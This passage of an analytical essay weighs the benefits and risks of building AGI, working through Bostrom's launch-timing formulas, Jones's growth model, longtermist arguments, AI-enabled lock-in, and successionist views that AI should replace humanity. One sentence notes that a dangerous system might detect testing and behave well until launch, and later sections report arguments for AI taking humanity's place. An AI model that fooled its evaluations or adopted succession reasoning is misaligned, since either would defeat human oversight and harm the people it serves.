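Scientists had spent about fifty years collecting well over 100,000 protein shapes for AlphaFold to learn from, and they could measure exactly how good its predictions were. Most medical problems don't have data like that. Knowing a protein's shape is also only one step towards a treatment. Someone still has to decide which protein matters in a disease, find a molecule that affects it and test that molecule in patients. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle, but says the big gains will come from a "virtual biologist" that does almost everything biologists do, including designing experiments and inventing new methods.

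Supporters of limited AI think they can build AI that does much more than AlphaFold without giving it so much independence. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is fairly autonomous but narrow. Aguirre wants governments to prevent the combination, partly by limiting the computing power developers may use, and to encourage AI tools that people control. He thinks such tools could provide most of what people want from AI.

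Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, proposed a more specific design with colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without having goals in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions, weighting each theory by its probability. For example, suppose it gave one theory of a disease a 60% probability and a rival theory 40%. If a drug had a 90% chance of working under the first theory and 20% under the second, it would estimate the drug's overall chance of working as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. It could also identify the experiment that would best distinguish the theories, and researchers would decide whether to run it. Nobody has yet built a system like this that can do the work of a good research team.

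Many of the benefits that AI companies advertise would not require AGI. Altman and Pachocki mention help with understanding a medical bill, learning a skill, starting a small business and caring for an elderly parent. A system that answers questions well could do much of this, and current systems already do some of it. They also mention making scientific discoveries, for which the case for AGI is stronger.

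AI's recent results in mathematics support that case, because they suggest that general systems can make discoveries for which nobody had built a narrow tool. A general system can combine ideas from different fields, which Amodei thinks biologists were slow to do with CRISPR. But this is mainly an argument for generality, and a general system can still be limited if it does not act on its own. A mathematician could ask such a system for a proof, check the answer and decide what to ask next.

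A more serious problem is that people are slow. If an AI system can choose an experiment, run it with laboratory robots and learn from the result in an hour, then waiting a day for a researcher to approve each step makes the work take about 25 times as long. Companies that let their systems act alone would therefore tend to beat those that did not. This makes it likely that someone will want to build AGI, but we can't infer from this how much patients would gain. Suppose AGI found a promising drug in a month, while researchers using limited AI needed two years. If trials took six years, patients would get the drug after about six years with AGI and eight with limited AI. AGI could work on many more drugs at once, but each would still need patients for its trials.

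The more that trials and other physical delays hold back progress, the less AGI can speed it up, which creates a tension in Amodei's argument. AGI's advantage over limited AI would be much larger if it could avoid those delays, for instance by simulating the human body well enough to replace most trials. But nobody knows whether such simulations are possible, or whether people could build them with limited AI.

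Limits on AI may also fail. Someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, much as developers already do with language models. Laws on computing power would make this harder, but they would need constant enforcement, and better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips. Limited AI can be dangerous even when the limits hold, since a narrow tool for designing medicines might also help someone design a poison. These risks are good reasons not to treat limited AI as safe, but they do less to justify building AGI, which could be misused in the same ways and could also act on its own.

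AGI's clearest advantage is speed, which matters most to people with few years left to live. A treatment for ageing that arrived in 30 years instead of 10 might be just as good for a child born today, but it would almost certainly come too late for someone who is now 80.

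## How much risk would the benefits justify for people now alive?

If AGI could stop people dying of old age, each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented. But if it could also kill everyone, building it would endanger those same people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much risk people alive today should accept in return for much longer lives. On some assumptions, they should accept a risk of over 90%. He takes the person-affecting view, so possible future people don't enter the calculation. He leaves the line between AGI and superintelligence vague because he thinks the argument doesn't depend on it.

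### Roulette or surgery?

Critics sometimes compare building AGI to Russian roulette, which is foolish to play even if the gun probably won't fire, because anyone who refuses to play is safe. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery, but without it he will probably die within months. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, because about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone now alive will die too unless something changes.

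He is right that a world without AGI isn't safe for the people in it. But his comparison with a heart patient fits some people much better than others. The patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years and a healthy child may have 70 or more. A failed operation would kill only the patient, but failed AGI could also kill a person's family and friends, along with everyone who never agreed to the risk.

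### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. A launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds and makes everyone's life longer. The model uses five quantities:

- x is the probability that the launch kills everyone.
- m0 is a person's yearly risk of dying without AGI.
- m1 is the yearly risk of dying after a successful launch.
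- q0 is the quality of a year of life without AGI.
- q1 is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If someone's yearly risk of dying never changes, their life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk. A risk of 1 in 40, for example, gives 40 years on average. So never launching gives each person q0/m0 quality-adjusted years, and launching gives (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching gives more if

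x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that AGI would give them 1,400 if it didn't kill them. The first number comes from a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. The second comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is roughly 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that risk forever would live about 1,400 more years on average. If a year of life is equally good either way, the break-even risk of AGI killing everyone is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At any lower risk, launching it would raise life expectancy.

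If AGI cured some diseases but not ageing, and people got 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

The 1,400 years assume a cure for ageing that doesn't exist yet. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections, but his argument doesn't require the cure to be certain. If a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and a 90% chance of giving them 60, the average is 194 years and the threshold is still 79%. People who trust expected value will find this reassuring, but others will think the reasoning is wrong if it lets a one-in-ten chance of a cure for ageing justify a three-in-four chance of killing everyone.

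### How long should people wait?

In practice people could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is now P and falls at a rate r per year, and quality of life stays the same. Delaying the launch by a short time, dt, has three effects on the average person:

1. They have a chance m0 × dt of dying before the launch. This would cost them (1 − P)/m1 years, which is the long life they could expect from launching.
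2. The risk of catastrophe falls by r × P × dt. This is worth r × P × dt/m1 years.
3. They live through the delay itself, which is worth dt.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as rP/m1 + 1 is greater than m0(1 − P)/m1. Multiplying by m1 and rearranging shows that the best moment to launch is when

P = (m0 − m1)/(r + m0).

If m0 is 1/40, m1 is 1/1,400 and r is 10%, this threshold is about 19%. If the risk started at 20%, people should wait the three and a half months it would take to fall that far. If it started below 19%, they should launch immediately.

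Bostrom's table gives 8.1 months for the same case. The difference arises because he uses "10% a year" to mean that the risk is 10% lower after a full year, which requires a continuous rate of −ln(0.9), or about 10.5%. The threshold is then 18.6% instead of 19.4%. This small change more than doubles the wait, so the exact number of months isn't reliable. The formula also reproduces the other entries in his table that are easy to check, except one that seems to be a mistake. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.

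The best wait before launching AGI is short if safety progress is either very slow or very fast. With a starting risk of 20%, people should launch immediately if the risk isn't falling, because waiting gains them nothing. They should wait 2.6 years if the risk falls by 50% a year, but only 9.5 months if it falls by 99% a year, because the safety work is soon done. Waits of decades make sense only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

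However, the model greatly overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. With an m0 of 1/40, 2.5% would die each year, or more than 200 million people. The estimate is too high because the model gives a child and a 90-year-old the same chance of dying this year, whereas most real deaths come late in life.

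This correction changes the timing a lot. With the real death rate in place of m0, the risk threshold for launching is about 6% today and might rise to 7% in ten years, as the people now alive grow older. A starting risk of 20% would take about ten years to fall to 7%, so people should wait about a decade rather than a few months. Bostrom's broader claim, that people now alive have strong reasons not to wait forever, still holds.

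### What lengthens or shortens the wait

Bostrom adds several complications to the basic model. The table shows how long people should wait if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
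| Life after AGI is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting the future gives a year of life less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years count for about 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable, and the risk threshold for launching now, rather than never, falls from 97% to 44%.

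Discounting can also shorten the wait if life after AGI would be much better, because waiting postpones that better life. If life would be twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Even an infinitely good life after AGI wouldn't justify launching it immediately however high the risk. If the risk is falling, people can improve their chance of reaching that life by waiting. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, they should wait until the risk is below about 34%.

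Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately. Bostrom allows for this risk aversion by making the value of a life proportional to its (discounted, quality-adjusted) length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so people should refuse the gamble unless their chance of winning is above 60%. This is fairly mild risk aversion, and someone who would want a 90% chance of winning should wait longer than the table suggests.

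Giving priority to people who are worse off usually shortens the wait, because old and sick people can't wait long and people with miserable lives have less to lose. In the basic formula, with r at 10%, someone with eight years left should want to launch once the risk is below 55%, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to 12%. Bostrom adds that poor people have fewer years left on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

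Bostrom rejects the alternative view that people who die young are the worst off and that anyone who reaches 70 has already had a full life. On that view, the young would have the strongest claim, and they have more to gain from waiting. He argues that old age is unattractive mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which AGI might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they evidently wanted to go on living.

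The argument from priority also assumes that AGI's benefits reach the people who are worse off. Suppose AGI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years for the richest half of humanity and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The average is still 720 years, so launching passes the test at any risk up to 94%. But the poorer half would face the same chance of death for no gain, so giving them priority would mean rejecting the launch however small the risk.

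### Tests and a late pause

People might also learn how dangerous a system is by testing it. In one of Bostrom's models, they start out thinking seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk. A system with an 80% risk usually fails, while systems with risks of 10% and 20% both usually pass, so the tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at measuring moderate risk.

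Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but it can either lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, because people launch early when the results are good. Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge act on them. The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't fool the tests, but a system that detected it was being tested might behave well until its launch.

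Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have built AGI but before they release it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 10%, and it falls too slowly afterward to justify waiting longer.

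If developers can also choose how fast to build AGI, it may be best to build it sooner and then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he chose his rates of safety progress to illustrate the idea, and nobody knows whether research would speed up that much. The plan also requires developers to stop just when a finished AGI could make them a fortune. If they hurried and then didn't pause, people would face the added risk of hurrying without the safety work the pause was meant to allow. Even if they did pause, a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

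The acceptable risk also depends on ordinary death rates. More people would die during a delay if systems close to AGI made war or engineered diseases more likely, and fewer would die if medicine slowed ageing without AGI. In the basic formula, the threshold for launching falls to zero when the death rate without AGI (m0) equals the rate with it (m1), because AGI would no longer make anyone live longer. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years.

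He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap. If limited AI could double the 40 years people have left, the formula's threshold would fall from 19% to about 10%. A starting risk of 20% would then justify waiting six and a half years instead of three and a half months.

### Longer lives or more money?

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's basic model comes from longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) also considers greater wealth, and asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if γ is higher, each doubling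 adds less than the one before.

Jones finds that, with log utility, the gains from AI can be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. In the version of his model that the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, AI brings extraordinary growth but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, or about one in three over 40 years. If γ is 2 or more, people should be far more cautious. Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AGI either kills everyone or raises growth to 10% a year. He finds that people should accept a 33% risk with log utility, but only 2% or less if γ is 2 or 3.

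A simplified example shows why curvature matters so much. Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth 6 units of well-being, and AI would make everyone 20 times richer at once. With log utility, a year would then be worth 6 + ln(20), or about 9 units, so people should accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/9, or 33%. If γ is 2, a year is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. That is 6 units now and 6.95 when people are 20 times richer. It can never reach 7, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Jones's figure is lower, partly because growth takes time and people would get richer without AI.

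Jones finds that this caution holds even if AI makes the economy grow without limit, as long as there is a limit to how much well-being consumption can bring. But if AI doubled people's remaining years without making them richer, they should accept a risk of up to 50%, whatever the value of γ. This is because γ measures the value of extra consumption, and here both the gain and the loss are in years of life. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk in Jones's model is much higher once AI also lowers death rates.

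This weakens one common argument for building AGI. The abundance Altman promises is mostly wealth, and people who are already comfortable shouldn't accept much risk of death to get richer. A cure for ageing could justify far more risk, so the case for accepting a large risk depends on AGI finding such a cure.

We don't know what value of γ is right for choices like this. As harsimony points out in *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma model*, Jones's model also assumes that society can decide collectively about AI, which is a big assumption when several companies are racing to build it.

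### Is a longer life expectancy enough?

Launching AGI can raise life expectancy and still be wrong. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In his simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. Nearly everyone would call that plan monstrous, even if a fair lottery chose the survivors.

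When a critic raised this on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it means we can't tell from the formula alone whether a launch is permissible. Bostrom also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress. But developers who switch on a system they think may kill everyone are doing more than letting technology progress.

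The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that people don't want what the model maximises. In *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects most would refuse even 1% and think the question absurd. He thinks overruling them on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests would be unacceptable paternalism.

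He gives no survey evidence, and people's answers to strange questions may not reveal much about what they want. Many people who say they don't want to live to 1,000 would take a pill that kept them healthy for another year, and might make the same choice every year. But that pill wouldn't risk killing them, and someone can want a longer life without being willing to risk death to get it.

People also care about more than how long they themselves will live. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better.

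His reply works only if people want their relatives to live longer but don't also want something to outlast them. A woman who dies at 85 may be comforted that her children and her country will go on without her. If AGI kills everyone, she loses that as well as her remaining years. Bostrom accepts that some people want the world not to end, but says this belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

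The model also has no outcome between success and death. If AI made every important decision for humans but kept them healthy for 1,400 years, this would count as a complete success in the basic model. One could lower q1, the quality of life after AGI, to reflect the loss of control. But if people would rather die than live under such a system, q1 would have to be negative, and the formula assumes that it is positive.

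### Leaving future people out

Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper ignores future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom acknowledges this and says that other factors matter for an overall judgement. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause". He worries that policymakers will remember the advice to hurry and forget the caveat, and he thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

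Bostrom pointed out on LessWrong that he had published several papers on the importance of future generations long before this one. He also said that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies. This is normal practice in philosophy. Still, the paper's abstract says that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

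Another critic in the discussion asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. Suppose people in the year 1400 had 25 years left on average, and found a machine with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of giving them all 1,400 years. Using it would have raised their life expectancy to 140 years, but nobody alive today would probably have been born. A firm believer in the person-affecting view could reply that this would have wronged nobody, since people who never exist can't be wronged, but most people alive today are probably glad that nobody had such a machine.

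Even a modest concern for later generations would favor a later launch. In Bostrom's basic case, with a starting risk of 20% and r at 10%, launching at the best moment for people now alive gives each of them about 1,120 more years on average and carries a 19% risk of extinction. Waiting ten years instead would give them about 1,020 years and reduce the risk to 7%. So by giving up about 9% of their life expectancy, people now alive could cut the risk of extinction by more than half.

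## What changes when future generations count?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. On the person-affecting view, the second war is only slightly worse, because it kills about 1% more people. Parfit thought it was far worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. On the impersonal view those lives count, so a risk that people now alive might accept in return for longer lives could be much too high.

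### Delay and extinction

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many future lives are at stake. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and many others, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay in settling these stars would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives. Bostrom estimated that the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second if computers could run human minds.

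Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though it looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a little of that time, while extinction loses all of it. He writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, each equally good. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of roughly ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion. The exact figure is a bit higher, because delay loses those years only if humanity survives. If the delay raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, it breaks even at 12.3 million years. By the same arithmetic, delaying AGI by a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more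 than about one in a billion.

Bostrom's argument requires that the value of lives adds up and that later lives count for nearly as much as earlier ones, but it doesn't require utilitarianism. If people discounted the future by 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and distant galaxies would hardly matter. Most philosophers who discuss this find such discounting hard to defend, because it implies that one death in Roman times was worse than millions of deaths now.

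### How long should humanity wait?

If AI were the only danger, humanity should keep waiting for as long as safety research was making a real difference. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end humanity in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* briefly describes an earlier model that weighs these risks against each other. Suppose that:

- h is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity.
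- As in the model for people now alive, P is the risk from launching AGI, and it falls at a rate r per year.
- A successful launch ends all the other dangers, and the goal is simply to make a safe future as likely as possible.

Delaying the launch by a short time, dt, reduces the AI risk by r × P × dt. It also adds a chance h × dt of losing a future that would have gone well with probability 1 − P. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as rP is greater than h(1 − P), and the best moment to launch is when

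P = h/(h + r).

If h is 0.1% and r is 10%, humanity should launch AGI when the risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, this takes 30 years. Waiting raises the chance of a safe future from 80% to 96%, despite a 3% chance that something else destroys humanity first.

In Bostrom's basic model, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best delay for people now alive is only a few months. The two formulas are nearly the same, but his uses a person's yearly risk of dying, which he sets at 2.5%, 25 times the extinction risk assumed here. Someone who dies during the delay loses any chance of benefiting from AGI, while humanity continues because people keep having children.

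The higher the risk from other dangers, the shorter the wait:

| Yearly risk from other dangers (h) | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 14 years |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | None |

Nobody knows which row is right. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% in his 2006 review of climate change, but *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this is at least ten times too high. Ord has put the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, but much of that comes from AI, which h excludes. Even if dangers other than AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity each century, the best wait would still be 22 years.

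The model also assumes that safety research keeps cutting the risk by the same proportion every year, which is optimistic over three decades. If the annual reduction dropped from 10% to 1% once the risk had fallen to 5%, humanity should launch at that point, after 14 years, because further waiting would add more danger than it removed.

### Would AGI protect people from other dangers?

Some people think the impersonal view favours building AGI, for this reason:

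1. Humanity faces dangers other than AI, and new technology will probably add to them.
2. AGI that people controlled would greatly reduce these dangers.
3. Without AGI, one of them would eventually destroy humanity.
4. So building AGI at some point is safer for humanity than never building it.

Bostrom suggests that AGI could help countries avoid wars and people defend themselves against new biological weapons. If the yearly chance of extinction without AGI stayed at 0.1% forever, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. Even an AGI with a 90% chance of killing everyone would be better than none, provided that success meant surviving for a billion years.

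The third premise is the weakest. Vaccines, arms treaties and limited AI could also reduce h, and if they reduced it enough, humanity could survive for a very long time without AGI. The second premise matters too, because AGI might remove only some of the danger. If AGI halved h from 0.1% to 0.05%, people who wanted humanity to last as long as possible should wait until the AI risk fell to about 0.5%, which would take 37 years instead of 30.

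Whether speed is safer depends on the kind of danger. A soldier crossing a field under sniper fire should run, because each extra second gives the sniper another chance. A soldier crossing a minefield gains nothing by running and may miss signs of a mine. Nuclear weapons are like the sniper, since they threaten people every year they exist. Launching AGI is more like crossing the minefield, because much of the danger comes from the launch itself, and care makes the launch safer.

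Systems close to AGI could add to the danger from war and engineered diseases. This would be a reason to finish AGI quickly once those systems existed, but it is also a reason to be slower to build those systems.

### Lock-in

In the timing model, any future in which humanity survives the launch is a success. But people could survive under rulers or values that nobody could ever change. In 1800, slavery was legal in much of the world. If governments had permanently locked in their laws that year, it would have been a catastrophe even if humanity survived for another billion years.

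Governments couldn't do this, because rulers die, soldiers change sides, foreign armies invade, and new technology upsets the balance of power. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), explain how AGI could remove these sources of change:

- A government could train an AI system to understand its values in detail and apply them to new situations. Unlike a written constitution, the system could answer questions about cases its makers never considered.
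- It could store copies in many places and correct any copying errors. If later systems seemed to be drifting from the original values, it could restart an original copy and ask for its judgement.
- AI systems could run the army and the police, so the government would no longer depend on human supporters who might desert it.
- If the government already dominated the world, it could stop anyone else from building a rival power.

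Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions or perhaps trillions of years. They argue that this is feasible but don't claim that it is likely, and they are less sure that anyone could stop an AI system's values from drifting than that its owners could store it safely. Holden Karnofsky had used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

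A regime could become permanent in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines leaders who secure their power for 10 years, then use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He also thinks rulers could live indefinitely, or design later generations to approve of them. Longer lives may matter less than loyal machines, since Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

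Lock-in also complicates the case for waiting until AI is safe. A dictator can rely on AI soldiers only if they obey, so research that makes AI more obedient could reduce the risk of extinction while making permanent tyranny easier. But some lock-in might be good. Most people would be happy to make a ban on slavery permanent, and some permanent rules may be needed to stop anyone from locking in worse ones.

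### The quality of the future

MacAskill thinks the quality of the future deserves about as much attention as survival. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of the value it could. Multiplying these gives 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction.

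The 10% figure is close to MacAskill's own view, but it depends on what people think a good future contains. A world in which everyone is healthy, free and happy might count as only 10% as good as a possible world with ten times as many people, but many would not regard the difference as a 90% loss. He also acknowledges that improving the quality of the future may be harder than improving the chance of survival.

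But if quality matters even moderately, it could change the best time to launch AGI. In the timing model, humanity loses a fraction h of its expected future to other dangers each year. If better laws and institutions raised the expected quality of the future by the same fraction each year, the gain would offset the loss. With h at 0.1%, quality would only have to rise from 10% to 10.01% in a year. Waiting would then be worthwhile for as long as the AI risk kept falling. If democracies were weakening, however, each year of delay might put AGI in worse hands.

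Ord has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then spends a long time working out what sort of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill's version is "viatopia", a society with very little existential risk, where many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. Such a delay could lose little by Bostrom's arithmetic, since even 10,000 years of reflection would use up only 0.001% of a billion-year future.

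It is less clear whether the reflection should come before or after AGI. If h stayed at 0.1% and people reflected for 1,000 years first, humanity would have a 63% chance of being destroyed before they finished. If they built AGI first to protect themselves, whoever controlled it might lock in their own values before the reflection had begun. Any institution strong enough to prevent this everywhere might also be able to lock in its own values. Bostrom similarly worries that enforcing a long pause in AI development might push the world towards totalitarianism.

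### Should possible people count?

Someone who takes the person-affecting view can reject the argument from future lives, because on that view failing to create people wrongs nobody, even if there would have been 10^23 of them. But the view has trouble explaining what is wrong with lock-in. The decision to build AGI will affect which people meet and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed if the decision had been different. If building AGI leads to a tyranny that begins in 2200, its subjects can't say they would have been better off without AGI, because they would never have lived. Some philosophers add that it is wrong to create miserable lives, even though there is no duty to create happy ones. This would count against a tyranny that made people wretched, but not against one that merely left their lives much worse than those of the people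 who could have existed instead.

### Is the future really so long?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts that possible people count but argues that the calculations exaggerate what is at stake. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20%, humanity would last four more centuries on average. Halving the risk this century would be worth half a century, because people would face the full risk again in the next one. On these assumptions, people who think humanity is in great danger should expect a short future, and so have less reason to make sacrifices for it.

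The same problem affects estimates of the number of future lives. Ten billion people per century for a million years would be 10^14 lives. Thorstad (2023) calculates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that a 20% risk per century reduces this to 4 × 10^10. He also points out that birth rates are falling, and cites one projection in which only about 30 billion more people are ever born, even if nothing kills humanity first.

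The future could still be huge if the danger is high now but soon becomes very low. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life in Thorstad's model. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. He doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would make humanity safe so quickly, but leaves open whether AI could.

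This creates a problem for people who want to build AGI soon to protect humanity. If AGI would make humanity safe for millions of years, a failed launch would lose that enormous future, so they should be very careful about when they launch it. If it wouldn't, less is at stake, but they also have less reason to build it for protection.

Thorstad's critics can also reply that nobody should be certain the danger will stay high. Suppose there is a 99% chance that humanity has four centuries left on average and a 1% chance that it will last a billion years. Its expected future is still about 100,000 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. People who trust expected value can therefore keep Bostrom's conclusion, though nearly all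 of the value then comes from a scenario they think has only a 1% chance of happening.

### Can anyone foresee distant effects?

Another objection is that people can't predict how their choices will affect the distant future. A farmer in the year 1000 who wanted to help people today would have had no idea what to do. MacAskill replies that history need not stay this unpredictable, just as a roulette ball bounces wildly but then settles in one slot. Extinction is permanent, and lock-in could be nearly permanent.

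This explains how an effect could last, but people also need to know whether it would be good. Delaying AGI by ten years might give researchers time to make it safe, or it might let a dictatorship build it first. People who want to build AGI now to protect the future face the same uncertainty. Avoiding extinction requires less foresight than choosing the right regime to lock in, because survivors can correct their mistakes if they keep the power to do so.

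Even the effects of extinction are uncertain. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If the chance of another species building a civilisation were also 50%, there would be a 25% chance that this part of the universe stayed empty. Preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first seems, assuming those civilisations would be as good as a human one. If AI killed or disempowered humanity, it would probably build a civilisation of its own. On the impersonal view, how much would be lost therefore depends on whether that civilisation would be worse than the one people would have built.

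## Would it matter if AI took humanity's place?

Some people think an AI civilisation would be better than a human one, and that this is a reason to build AGI. They want succession, which means the replacement of humanity by AI as the main bearer of civilisation. Their argument goes like this:

1. What matters morally is minds and how well their lives go, whatever species they belong to.
2. AI could have minds whose lives go much better than human lives, and there could be far more of them.
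3. So a world that belonged to AI could be better than one that belonged to people.
4. People have reason to bring about a better world if it costs them little.
5. So people have reason to build AGI and let it take their place.

Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" to mean the belief that humanity should give control of its future to an all-powerful AI. Succession goes further, because people would survive a handover. Succession also differs from the hope that people will merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that the heirs in those plans would be altered versions of people, while successionists would accept heirs built from scratch.

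The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks that few people hold the view, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a meeting of successionists in New York in September 2025, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

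### What successionists defend

The roboticist Hans Moravec described machines succeeding humanity in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he predicts that machines will learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. He says culture will then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies, and humanity will be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

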